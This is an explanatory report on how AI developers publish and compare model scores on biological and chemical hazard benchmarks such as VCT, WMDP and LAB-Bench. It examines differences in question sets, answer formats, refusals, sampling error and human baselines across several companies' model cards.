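# Comparing AI developers' published scores on biological and chemical hazard tests

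## The shared tests and the reports that publish their scores

Companies that develop large AI models test them for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish some of the results in a model card (some companies call it a system card or model report), a document released with the model that describes what it can do and how the company tested it. Several developers use the same few question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), but their percentage scores may not measure the same thing. Developers choose different versions of the questions, test different versions of their models, count refusals differently, and decide for themselves which results to publish.

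### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed model cards as a standard form of disclosure, chiefly with ethics and fairness in mind rather than weapons. It also said that if such cards became standard, people choosing a model could "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way".

Today the developer writes the model card and publishes it alongside the release, often in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed checklist for these reports, describes in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. One example of these reports is the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, which also does business as SpaceXAI. The company dated the card 12 August 2026 and reissued it five days later with several corrected results. The card runs to about forty pages, mostly on coding,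 office work and engineering, with three pages on biology and chemistry.

In California, publication is no longer purely voluntary. A 2025 state law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models (roughly, the largest and most capable ones) to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The report must summarise the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) interprets the law to mean that a developer that already discloses the required information in a model card has complied.

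Developers also use the scores in decisions about releases and safeguards. Many of the leading companies have a written safety policy under which they test each new model for dangerous abilities, and they cite the results when arguing that a release is safe enough. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter tier of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company said the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons had improved so much that it could not clearly rule out the model giving significant help to people with basic technical training. xAI's policy sets thresholds on VCT, WMDP and other tests, and the company concluded that Grok 4.6 falls below those for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both legitimate research and harm.

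### Why developers use proxy tests

A direct test of whether a model could help build a weapon would require somebody to try building one. As partial substitutes, developers can run trials in which volunteers attempt a related task with or without the model, or have experts try to get dangerous help out of it, but both take time and skilled people. A question set that a computer can grade is easy to run on every new model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that such sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also described them as the only kind of evaluation that outsiders can easily compare across companies. Later sections examine how easy that comparison is.

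A public list of questions and answers on weapon-making would work as a manual. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by asking about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous knowledge. This makes it a proxy test for an ability nobody can test directly.

Li and colleagues made one attempt to check whether scores on the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. While writing the test, they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they later ran two open models on those as well. The models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is encouraging, but results from two modest 2023 models are weak evidence that the proxy is reliable today.

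Even a good proxy supports firmer conclusions from a low score than from a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be harmless, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg add that written tests barely measure two other obstacles, manual laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

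### The main shared tests

VCT is a 2025 test from SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention. It is meant to measure how well a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. This takes knowledge that people tend to pick up from colleagues and seldom find in textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

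SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. Some developers have instead used a single-select version, with only one correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) call this a significantly easier task in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*.

Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on VCT, even though they had internet access and SecureBio had matched the questions to their specialities. The strict scoring probably accounts for part of that. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts are worse than expected at finding the consensus. Either way, outscoring the experts on this test is easier than it sounds. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, and it cautions that VCT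 does not measure hazardousness as such, because every technique in it has everyday beneficial uses.

WMDP is a year older. A consortium of academics and consultants led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in March 2024, at a cost of more than $200,000. This report uses two of its three parts, WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem; the third covers cyberattacks. Every question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. WMDP was meant both to measure hazardous knowledge and to support research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers can use the public question set to test whether the knowledge has gone. In the first demonstration, unlearning reduced the open model Yi-34B's score on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing.

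The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. The later published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668, and Ho and Berg give 1,273 for WMDP-Bio and 408 for WMDP-Chem. The expert scores that Reed and colleagues compare with WMDP results come from 2025 work by a group separate from the test's makers.

Ho and Berg think WMDP is a weaker indicator of real danger than VCT, since many of its questions resemble a science quiz. WMDP also leaves little room for higher scores. GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the first version of the biology questions in 2024, and xAI reports 90.0% for Grok 4.6. When every strong model scores near the maximum, a gap of a point or two between companies provides very little information.

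LAB-Bench had a different purpose altogether. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, announced it in July 2024 for FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research, and the point was to find out whether models could do the everyday work of a biologist. Nobody designed it to measure danger. It has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, and FutureHouse keeps a fifth of them private so that it can notice if models have trained on the rest. Four categories turn up in model cards as evidence about biological risk:

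- ProtocolQA, on finding faults in laboratory procedures
- SeqQA, on working with DNA and protein sequences
- FigQA, on reading scientific figures
- Cloning Scenarios, 41 long problems about cutting, joining and copying DNA, each of which would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes

To write a ProtocolQA question, the question-writer typically takes an ordinary published procedure and plants an error in it, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model reads the altered procedure, is told how the experiment failed, and chooses from a list the change that would fix it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses the temperature example to explain how experts write questions for the successor test, where the model has to name the error without a list. The skill is useful, including to a person growing a dangerous virus. But Ho and Berg point out that such a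 person could look up the correct procedure, which leaves some doubt about what the test measures.

Humans score higher on LAB-Bench than on VCT. Experts got 79% on ProtocolQA, and *Biomni*, which presents an AI agent for biomedical research, gives 78.8% as the human level on SeqQA. The human score for Cloning Scenarios is less reliable. Rodriques concedes that it may be unreasonably low, because the problems were so laborious that the people FutureHouse recruited often did not think them worth their time. FutureHouse also let its human participants use any tool except AI chatbots, but gave the models no tools. Laurent and colleagues report that models have since come close to the maximum score or passed human level in several LAB-Bench categories, which was one reason for writing a harder successor.

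BioLP-Bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, resembles ProtocolQA. The model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail and ignore harmless changes made to the same text. It answers in its own words, and a second AI model grades the answer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the test as covering eleven techniques, from copying DNA to infecting cells with a virus, and gives results for four models between 12.5% and 25.0%. The error margins on those results are about what 750 to 800 graded answers would produce, which gives a rough idea of the test's size. The human baseline of 38% comes from graduate students, whereas FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists for LAB-Bench.

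### How developers describe the set-up

A percentage on any of these tests applies to one version of a model tested under one set of conditions, and model cards have their own terms for these versions and conditions.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training. Developers save many, so the one a tester sees may differ from the one the public gets. xAI ran its Grok 4.6 tests on the final deployed checkpoint except where otherwise noted in the card, whereas SecureBio has tested unfinished checkpoints for OpenAI before release.

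Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. They can hide a model's abilities, so developers often measure those abilities on a helpful-only model, a version without learned refusals or filters. Other tests remove only some of the safeguards. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off, but the model still had its learned refusals and turned down many requests in a separate set of protein-design tasks.

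Elicitation covers everything a tester does to bring out a model's ability, including the prompt wording, tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its steps. A weak harness can make a strong model score poorly, particularly on long tasks where the model has to search, write code or use a database.

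### Two scores on the same test

In April 2026 SecureBio ran VCT on a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 and measured 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That was the highest score of any leading model SecureBio had tested, and higher than the score of every virologist who had taken the test. Four months later xAI reported 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Its previous model, Grok 4.5, had scored 65.5%, and in the card xAI describes the difference as a small uptick.

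The published documents alone do not show whether Grok 4.6 or GPT-5.5 is better at virology. Grok 4.6 scored fifteen points higher, about fifty times SecureBio's margin of error, and it may really be that much better. But SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the full set of questions, images included, at least ten times at the "xhigh" effort setting, and saw no refusals. xAI used its "high" setting with its production safeguards off, and its card does not give the answer format, the number of questions, the number of runs or a human score. Any of these could affect the comparison, and the answer format could affect it a great deal. Reed and colleagues show that OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 59% on the version of VCT that OpenAI used and 44% on SecureBio's.

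## What makes two scores comparable

Two scores on a test are comparable when the difference between them comes from the models and not from the testing method. Stating this condition exactly requires listing everything that goes into a score.

### The inputs to a score

A published score S depends on eight things:

S = f(C, Q, F, G, E, R, K, J)

- C is the checkpoint. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI notes that the checkpoints SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model".
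- Q is the question set. OpenAI tests virology on 350 SecureBio questions, while SecureBio's own VCT has 322.
- F is the answer format together with the scoring rule. As Laurent and colleagues mention, developers such as OpenAI wrote versions of ProtocolQA in which the model answers in its own words.
- G is the set of safeguards that the tester leaves on.
- E is elicitation. In one table of biology results OpenAI sets a model called GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beside GPT-5.5 Pro, which gets roughly ten times the computing budget for its answers.
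- R is the treatment of refusals. A tester can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave the question out. On one test OpenAI also works out what the score would be if every refusal were a success.
- K is the number of runs.
- J is the grader, which may be an answer key, a person or another AI model.

The gap between two models' scores measures the difference in C only if the other seven inputs match, or if someone has measured how each mismatch changes the score. A mismatch in K matters least, because extra runs make an average steadier without raising or lowering it, unless the tester keeps the best run instead of the average.

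SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's score on World Class Bio, a 96-question test of rare expert knowledge, with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. The score was 68% either way, so readers can ignore the harness on this test, at least for this model.

Applying such a measurement to another model is riskier. The fifteen-point gap between o3's scores on the two versions of VCT is not a reliable correction for other models' scores on the easier version, because the effect of the format depends on the model. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options probably gains more from a single-select format than one that is not.

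### Higher score, greater ability, greater risk

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 and the other OpenAI models it tested all scored below the 54% that PhD scientists reached on open-ended ProtocolQA. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5 on a test with the same name. These two documents are enough to establish that Grok 4.5 scored higher.

The claim that Grok 4.5 is better at finding faults in laboratory procedures is supported only if the scores are comparable and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap of more than thirty points is large enough, but the scores do not look comparable. OpenAI asks the model how to fix the procedure, whereas xAI asks it to identify the single most important mistake, which may well be easier. The graders may also differ in strictness. A real difference in ability could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

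To support the claim that "Grok 4.5 poses more biological risk", the test must also measure something that matters for making a weapon, and a person with bad intentions must be able to access the ability. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on designing DNA sequences to evade the screening that DNA sellers use. The helpful-only version set a new record, while the version meant for launch, which had learned to refuse such requests, declined the task. The two have much the same underlying ability, but the launch version is far less useful to an attacker as long as its refusals hold. By the same reasoning, a weaker model with poor safeguards could be more dangerous than a stronger model with better ones.

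Developers often test ability and behaviour under different conditions. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort and tested for disallowed content at the lowest. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the 87.0% score as a sign of broad scientific competence, not as evidence that the model gives weapons help. That distinction is correct, although the company has an obvious interest in making it.

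### Reproducibility and validity

Comparability is easy to confuse with reproducibility, which is whether a tester can get the same score again, and with validity, which is whether the test measures the danger. A score can have any of these properties without the others.

SecureBio's VCT scores are probably the most comparable ones available, because one organisation puts the same questions to models from many companies. But outsiders cannot reproduce the GPT-5.5 result, because SecureBio had the unreleased checkpoints for only one week, without the content filter that ordinary users face. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model, harness or test is private.

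SecureBio has published two different figures for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio. In April it measured 53.2%, plus or minus 0.6 points. According to its later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The later figure may be for the released model, or may come from a different harness. Whatever the reason, the 0.6-point margin is far too small to represent the full uncertainty about GPT-5.5's score.

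Even if OpenAI and xAI each got the same score every time they reran their own ProtocolQA test, the thirty-point gap between their scores would still reflect differences in both the models and the test methods.

Scores on BixBench, a test of computational biology, may be comparable without being a valid measure of danger. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 93.8%, and nothing in xAI's two descriptions suggests that the test conditions changed. But SpaceXAI says that BixBench does not test for weapons assistance.

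Some scores can't be reproduced because someone made a mistake. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 lists a score of 38.4% on DeepSearchQA, a web-search test, but its next card lists 85.3% for the same model. In the older card, the DeepSearchQA scores for Grok 4.5 and a competitor's model are identical to their scores on RelBench, a database test, printed a page earlier. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong results. An outsider could catch the error only because the company happened to publish the DeepSearchQA score twice.

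### Sampling error

Even with all eight inputs fixed, chance affects a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that its makers could have used. A model's average then varies for two reasons: the draw may include an unusual number of questions that the model happens to know, and the model may answer the same question differently on another day. With n questions and K runs of each,

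variance of the average = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another, and V_within measures how much its results vary on a single question. Repeating the test shrinks only V_within / K, so the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains.

For one run with answers marked right or wrong, V_between and V_within add up to p(1 − p), where p is the score. Taking SecureBio's 52% on 322 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

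√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, about 5.5 points, so it runs from roughly 46.5% to 57.5%.

SecureBio's own margin is much narrower, at 0.3 points over ten or more runs. Its report does not define this figure, which almost certainly describes variation between runs. A standard error that accounted for the choice of questions would be at least 0.9 points after ten runs, even if every question were equally hard for the model, and reducing it to 0.3 would take more than sixty runs.

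If 0.3 is the standard error of a ten-run average, GPT-5.5's answers varied very little from run to run, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance in a single run's score comes from differences between questions. Averaging the ten runs would then reduce the full standard error only from 2.8 points to about 2.6.

SecureBio's figure is a reasonable estimate only of how far the average would move if SecureBio put the same 322 questions to the same checkpoint again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that run-to-run variation is enough only when those specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with a published question list. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in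 benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. The wider interval is the one to use here, because concern about biological weapons isn't limited to these 322 questions.

The margin of error may be too narrow because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. VCT's contributors wrote several questions each on average, so some questions may draw on the same person's speciality. When Miller allowed for related questions on a reading test, the standard error tripled. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions from only 52 laboratory procedures, so its questions are also related by design.

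Prompt wording and the choice of AI grader also add error to a score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them on safety. Adding more questions does not remove this error, because it narrows the confidence interval around a score that would still shift with a different prompt or grader.

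The gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on VCT is still large after the basic correction. If xAI used all 322 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the fifteen-point gap is four standard errors rather than fifty times SecureBio's margin. Chance in the choice of questions is still a poor explanation for the gap, and the remaining explanations are the models and the unmatched inputs. The "small uptick" from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, however, could easily be due to chance, because it is 1.9 points, about half the standard error for two separate samples of that size.

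### The fall in Grok's ProtocolQA score

xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on open-ended ProtocolQA, down from its predecessor's 87.0%. Taken at face value, this means the newer model is worse at troubleshooting laboratory work, even though its score on the multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions was higher, at 80.7% compared with 71.1%.

xAI does not say how many questions it used. OpenAI's open-ended version has 108, and both Grok scores fit that number: 94 correct answers make 87.0%, and 86 make 79.6%. Two arbitrary percentages would both fit only a little over 1% of the time. A set of 54 questions would fit as well, so the count remains an inference, but 108 is the likelier number. The fit also suggests that xAI ran the test once per model, since an average over several runs could land between whole numbers of questions.

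Treating the two results as separate samples, the standard errors are 3.2 points for Grok 4.5 and 3.9 for Grok 4.6. Standard errors combine by their squares:

√(3.2² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.0

The 7.4-point fall is about one and a half standard errors, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2.5 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

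That calculation ignores useful information, because both models presumably answered the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so the two scores move up and down together. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the difference between the models on each question. Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers that to about 8, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to 2 to 4.

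The standard paired method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favour one model more than coin tosses would. Grok 4.5 missed 14 of the 108 questions, and Grok 4.6 missed 22. If Grok 4.6 missed all of the same 14, the disagreements split eight to nil, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. If it got three of the 14 right, it missed eleven that Grok 4.5 got right, and a split of eleven to three just misses the usual 5% standard. The fall is therefore statistically significant only if Grok 4.6 got two or fewer of the 14 right.

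Wang's rule of thumb is that, across many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score. Here that would be 3.2 to 3.9 points, making the fall roughly two standard errors, which is about the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Model cards rarely let an outsider make a paired comparison, which requires each model's result on each question, because they usually give only one average per test. Comparing models from different companies also requires identical questions, and the 350-question and 322-question virology sets are not identical. Hazardous content is a fair reason to keep the questions private, but developers can publish the comparison without revealing them. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. STREAM calls for uncertainty measures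 and the number of runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes an exact McNemar test on how often the model avoids producing disallowed content. A drop of 5.1 points on sexual content was statistically significant, but a drop of 7.7 points on hate was not, so the size of a drop doesn't by itself show whether it is significant. OpenAI mentions no such test for the ProtocolQA results in the same card.

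Another reason to be cautious about Grok's fall is that it is the largest drop among the seven biology and chemistry accuracy scores on which xAI compares the models. If nothing had really changed and the seven results were independent, there would still be about a two in three chance of at least one gap this many standard errors wide.

The other reason is that xAI may not have retested the older model. The Grok 4.6 card repeats all six biology and chemistry scores first published for Grok 4.5, identical to the decimal, which would be unlikely if xAI had rerun the tests. If xAI changed its prompt or grader between the two releases, the 7.4 points include the effect of that change, and a paired test could not remove it. xAI could resolve most of the doubt by rerunning both models on the 108 questions, several times each and with the same grader, and publishing the paired result.

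## Question sets, answer formats and human baselines

Two companies' VCT scores may be based on different questions or different rules for what counts as a right answer. Since 2025, scores under that name or a close variant have come from an early question set with single-select answers, the final 322 questions with multiple-response answers, the text-only part of the test, a 350-question set that OpenAI used, and a successor called VCT-v2. xAI also has an internal test named Biosecurity VCT, on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%, about twenty points below its score on the test that xAI calls simply VCT. xAI cites the same reference for both tests.

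### What the answer format does to a score

A VCT question describes a laboratory problem and gives four to ten statements about it, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. Under SecureBio's strict multiple-response rule, a model that marks five of six statements correctly gets no credit. In a single-select version, a model can be uncertain about most of the options and still get credit.

Random guessing scores higher on single-select questions than on multiple-response ones. A random pick on a single-select question is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. On a multiple-response question, a model that marks each statement true or false at random gets the whole set right about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

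The format matters even more for a test-taker with partial knowledge. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. In single-select, suppose also that exactly one statement is true and that the test-taker picks at random among those that look true, or among all six if none does. The expected scores are then

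multiple-response = q⁶

single-select = q(1 − q⁶) / (6(1 − q)) + (1 − q)q⁵ / 6

| Statements judged correctly (q) | Multiple-response score | Single-select score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 17% |
| 78% | 23% | 47% |
| 90% | 53% | 71% |
| 97% | 83% | 90% |

Real test-takers don't judge statements independently, so these figures illustrate the effect but can't be used to convert one company's score into another's. They show that the same knowledge could plausibly earn 23% in one format and 47% in the other, and that the gap is widest for a test-taker of middling skill and shrinks as the scores approach 100%.

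### OpenAI's o3 and o1

OpenAI (2025) released its card for o3 on 16 April 2025, before SecureBio had published the multiple-response method it now recommends. OpenAI used an early question set, slightly different from the final one, and stated in the card that the format was single-select. o3 and the previous model, o1, both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. When SecureBio later ran both models on its own version of the test, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

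Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the saturation point of the easier version, where it could no longer separate them. That is plausible, but the format probably isn't the whole explanation. In the simple calculation above, multiple-response scores of 44% and 35% correspond to single-select scores of about 65% and 58%, which narrows the gap only from nine points to seven.

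A true ceiling near 59% would mean that a large share of the early questions had doubtful answer keys or other flaws, which SecureBio may have fixed in the final set. Chance may also have contributed. If the early set had about 350 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points for two separate samples, so unlucky sampling could hide a real gap of seven points.

SecureBio's test differed from OpenAI's in its format, its questions and probably its prompts and model settings. This is therefore strong evidence that the choice of version can hide a real improvement, but weaker evidence of how many points the format alone accounts for. Between the two versions, o3's score fell 15 points and o1's fell 24, so there is no fixed number to subtract from a single-select score.

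### Versions in other cards

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the early question set with single-select answers, according to Reed and colleagues. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, published a month earlier, used the multiple-response version, so the three companies' virology scores available that summer came from two different tests.

OpenAI has since adopted SecureBio's strict rule, although its cards do not make clear when. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes 350 "fully held-out" questions, labels them "MCQ" (multiple-choice questions) and gives no scoring rule. The July card for GPT-5.6 has 350 questions and the strict rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the strict rule and 322 questions, the same number as SecureBio's own test. It still uses the "MCQ" label, so readers can't infer the format from the words "multiple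 choice".

OpenAI's switch from 350 questions to 322 makes its scores easier to compare with SecureBio's but harder to compare with its own earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on the larger set and Astra scored 55.8% on the smaller one, a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. SecureBio's results, which OpenAI summarises in the same cards, show a larger gain, from 53.5% for Sol to 57.8% for Astra. The change of questions is one possible reason for the discrepancy. Another is that Astra refused about 7% of OpenAI's questions, and refusals lower its score in OpenAI's main figure but not in SecureBio's.

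### Grok 4's changing score

Grok 4's VCT score appears in three xAI cards, and the last one has a different number. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025), the model scored 0.60 through the developer API and 0.71 in the web product, perhaps because it had different tools in each. xAI says it removed safeguards and used only the text-only questions, but it doesn't say how many there were or how the model had to answer them.

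xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, repeats the 0.60 next to a score of 0.61 for the new model. The company again specifies text-only questions, and this time calls VCT a multiple-choice test. The web score of 0.71 is absent.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) lists VCT scores of 0.55 for Grok 4 and 0.54 for Grok 4.20. xAI no longer mentions a text-only restriction and does not acknowledge that Grok 4's score has changed. Grok 4's scores on the other five biology and chemistry tests in the table are the same as in November. xAI most likely changed its VCT set-up and ran Grok 4 again, but it is hard to tell what changed.

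It may have switched from the 101 text-only questions to all 322. If Grok 4 still got 60% on the text-only questions, its score on the 221 questions with images would be

(0.55 × 322 − 0.60 × 101) / 221 ≈ 0.53

which is believable. But Grok 4 was poor at reading images, with only 29% on FigQA, and Grok 4.20 reached 66% on that test after xAI trained it on images. If the new VCT set included images, Grok 4.20 should have beaten Grok 4, and instead it scored a point lower. That is only modest evidence against the theory, since a virologist may be able to answer some of the questions without looking closely at the picture.

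A switch from single-select to multiple-response is a less likely explanation for the fall, because o3 and o1 lost far more than five points between the two formats. If xAI was still using the 101 text-only questions, the fall amounts to about five questions, which a new prompt, a new grader or a rerun could explain.

If xAI did rerun Grok 4, that was good practice. Grok 4.20's score of 0.54 would have looked like a decline from Grok 4's old score of 0.60, but it is close to the new score of 0.55, which suggests that the two models are about equally good. The company only needed to add a sentence saying what it had changed.

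In the 2026 cards for the next two models, SpaceXAI reports 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and xAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Both cards describe the problems as multimodal, which implies that the test included images. Neither card gives an answer format for VCT, although both label WMDP and LAB-Bench as multiple-choice. Both also leave Grok 4.20 out of the comparison, so an outsider can't tell how much of the eleven-point rise from April to July came from a better model and how much from a different test.

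| Card | VCT scores | xAI's description of the test |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 4: 0.60 (API), 0.71 (web) | Text-only |
| xAI, November 2025 | Grok 4: 0.60; Grok 4.1 Thinking: 0.61 | Text-only, multiple-choice |
| xAI, April 2026 | Grok 4: 0.55; Grok 4.20: 0.54 | Multiple-choice |
| SpaceXAI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 65.5% | Multimodal |
| xAI, August 2026 | Grok 4.5: 65.5%; Grok 4.6: 67.4% | Multimodal |

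There is some reason to suspect that xAI uses an easier version of the VCT than SecureBio does. As of September 2026, the highest VCT score SecureBio had observed was Astra's 57.8%. Grok 4.6's score is almost ten points higher. Grok 4's web score from 2025 is thirteen points higher than Astra's, even though Grok 4 is more than a year older, but it covers only the text-only questions.

Grok 4.6 could really be fifteen points better than GPT-5.5, which scored 52% in SecureBio's test, but SecureBio may not have tested Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.6's score of 67% came from single-select questions, which is not stated, the calculation above converts it to a multiple-response score of about 48%, slightly below GPT-5.5's.

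### Open-ended ProtocolQA and the LAB-Bench average

OpenAI made its open-ended version of ProtocolQA by removing the answer options from 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions. The company says this makes the test harder and more realistic, and it is surely right, since a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of fixes that is guaranteed to include one that works.

The change also makes AI models look weaker relative to human experts. On the multiple-choice version, xAI reported 79% for Grok 4.1 in 2025, level with the human experts. On OpenAI's open-ended version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% and Astra 41.4%, both well below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54%. Both models are much newer than Grok 4.1, so the format explains their lower scores far better than a lack of ability does.

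xAI has made the same switch, with a strange result. Grok 4.20 scored 79% on the multiple-choice version in April 2026, and Grok 4.5 scored 87% on an open-ended version in July. Removing the options should have made the test harder. Grok 4.5 is a newer model and may be better at this kind of problem, but a higher score on a supposedly harder test is further reason to think that xAI's open-ended version, which asks only for the most important mistake, is easier than OpenAI's.

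The two newest Grok cards also combine several parts of LAB-Bench into one multiple-choice score, 71.1% for Grok 4.5 and 80.7% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI says the questions test reasoning about protocols, sequences and cloning, which suggests they come from ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios. It doesn't name the parts, give their separate scores or explain how it weighted them. Its earlier cards gave separate scores for ProtocolQA, FigQA and Cloning Scenarios.

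The weighting matters when the parts differ in difficulty. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 79% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, and 67% on Cloning Scenarios, which has 41. Its average would be 73% if the two parts counted equally and about 76% if every question did, so a developer could gain almost three points by changing the formula.

A combined score can also rise while some of its component scores fall. Grok 4.6's average was nearly ten points higher than Grok 4.5's, but its score on open-ended ProtocolQA was lower. Separate results would show whether it also did worse on the multiple-choice protocol questions and made up for that with higher scores on the sequence and cloning questions.

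### Human baselines

Developers often put a human score next to a model's score to help readers interpret it. For VCT, the human score is almost always 22.1%, the average for SecureBio's expert virologists, who answered questions only in their own specialities and under the strict multiple-response rule.

In its first Grok 4 card, xAI set this figure beside the model's text-only scores of 0.60 and 0.71 and called the performance superhuman. The experts' average covered more than the text-only questions, and xAI did not give their average for those questions alone. If xAI used a single-select format, the model also had an easier task than the experts. But the model had to answer questions from every sub-area, while the experts could stay within their own. The experts would probably have scored lower on the full test, so this difference makes the model look worse by comparison than it should.

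Even with these problems, Grok 4 probably beat the average expert. In the calculation above, an expert who scores about 22% under the strict rule would score roughly 47% in single-select, still below Grok 4's 60%. But the result would be much less impressive, because the model would lead by thirteen points instead of almost forty.

Even careful critics can mix answer formats. Reed and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for leaving human scores out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and redraw the company's chart with expert scores added. For virology, they compare the experts' average on the multiple-response version with Gemini's score on the single-select version, because they had no human score for the latter. Their caption acknowledges the mismatch.

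SecureBio uses a better method. It compares the model with each expert on only the questions that the expert answered, which removes the differences in format and subject matter. By that measure, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of SecureBio's study. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them. However, an expert's result can be based on very few questions. On another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, the one expert who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions.

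OpenAI followed a similar principle when it changed ProtocolQA. It recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to take the open-ended version, instead of reusing FutureHouse's 79% baseline. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the result, 54%, the "consensus expert baseline", but in the next two cards it describes the same figure as the 80th percentile of expert performance, meaning that about four in five experts scored no higher.

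The two descriptions lead to different conclusions. If 54% is the 80th percentile, a model that scores 41% is below the best experts but may well be above the typical one. OpenAI was also inconsistent about VCT, calling 22.1% the median in April and the mean in July. It now uses a threshold of 31%, close to the 80th percentile of the virologists. The inconsistency about VCT matters less in practice because OpenAI's recent models score above both figures.

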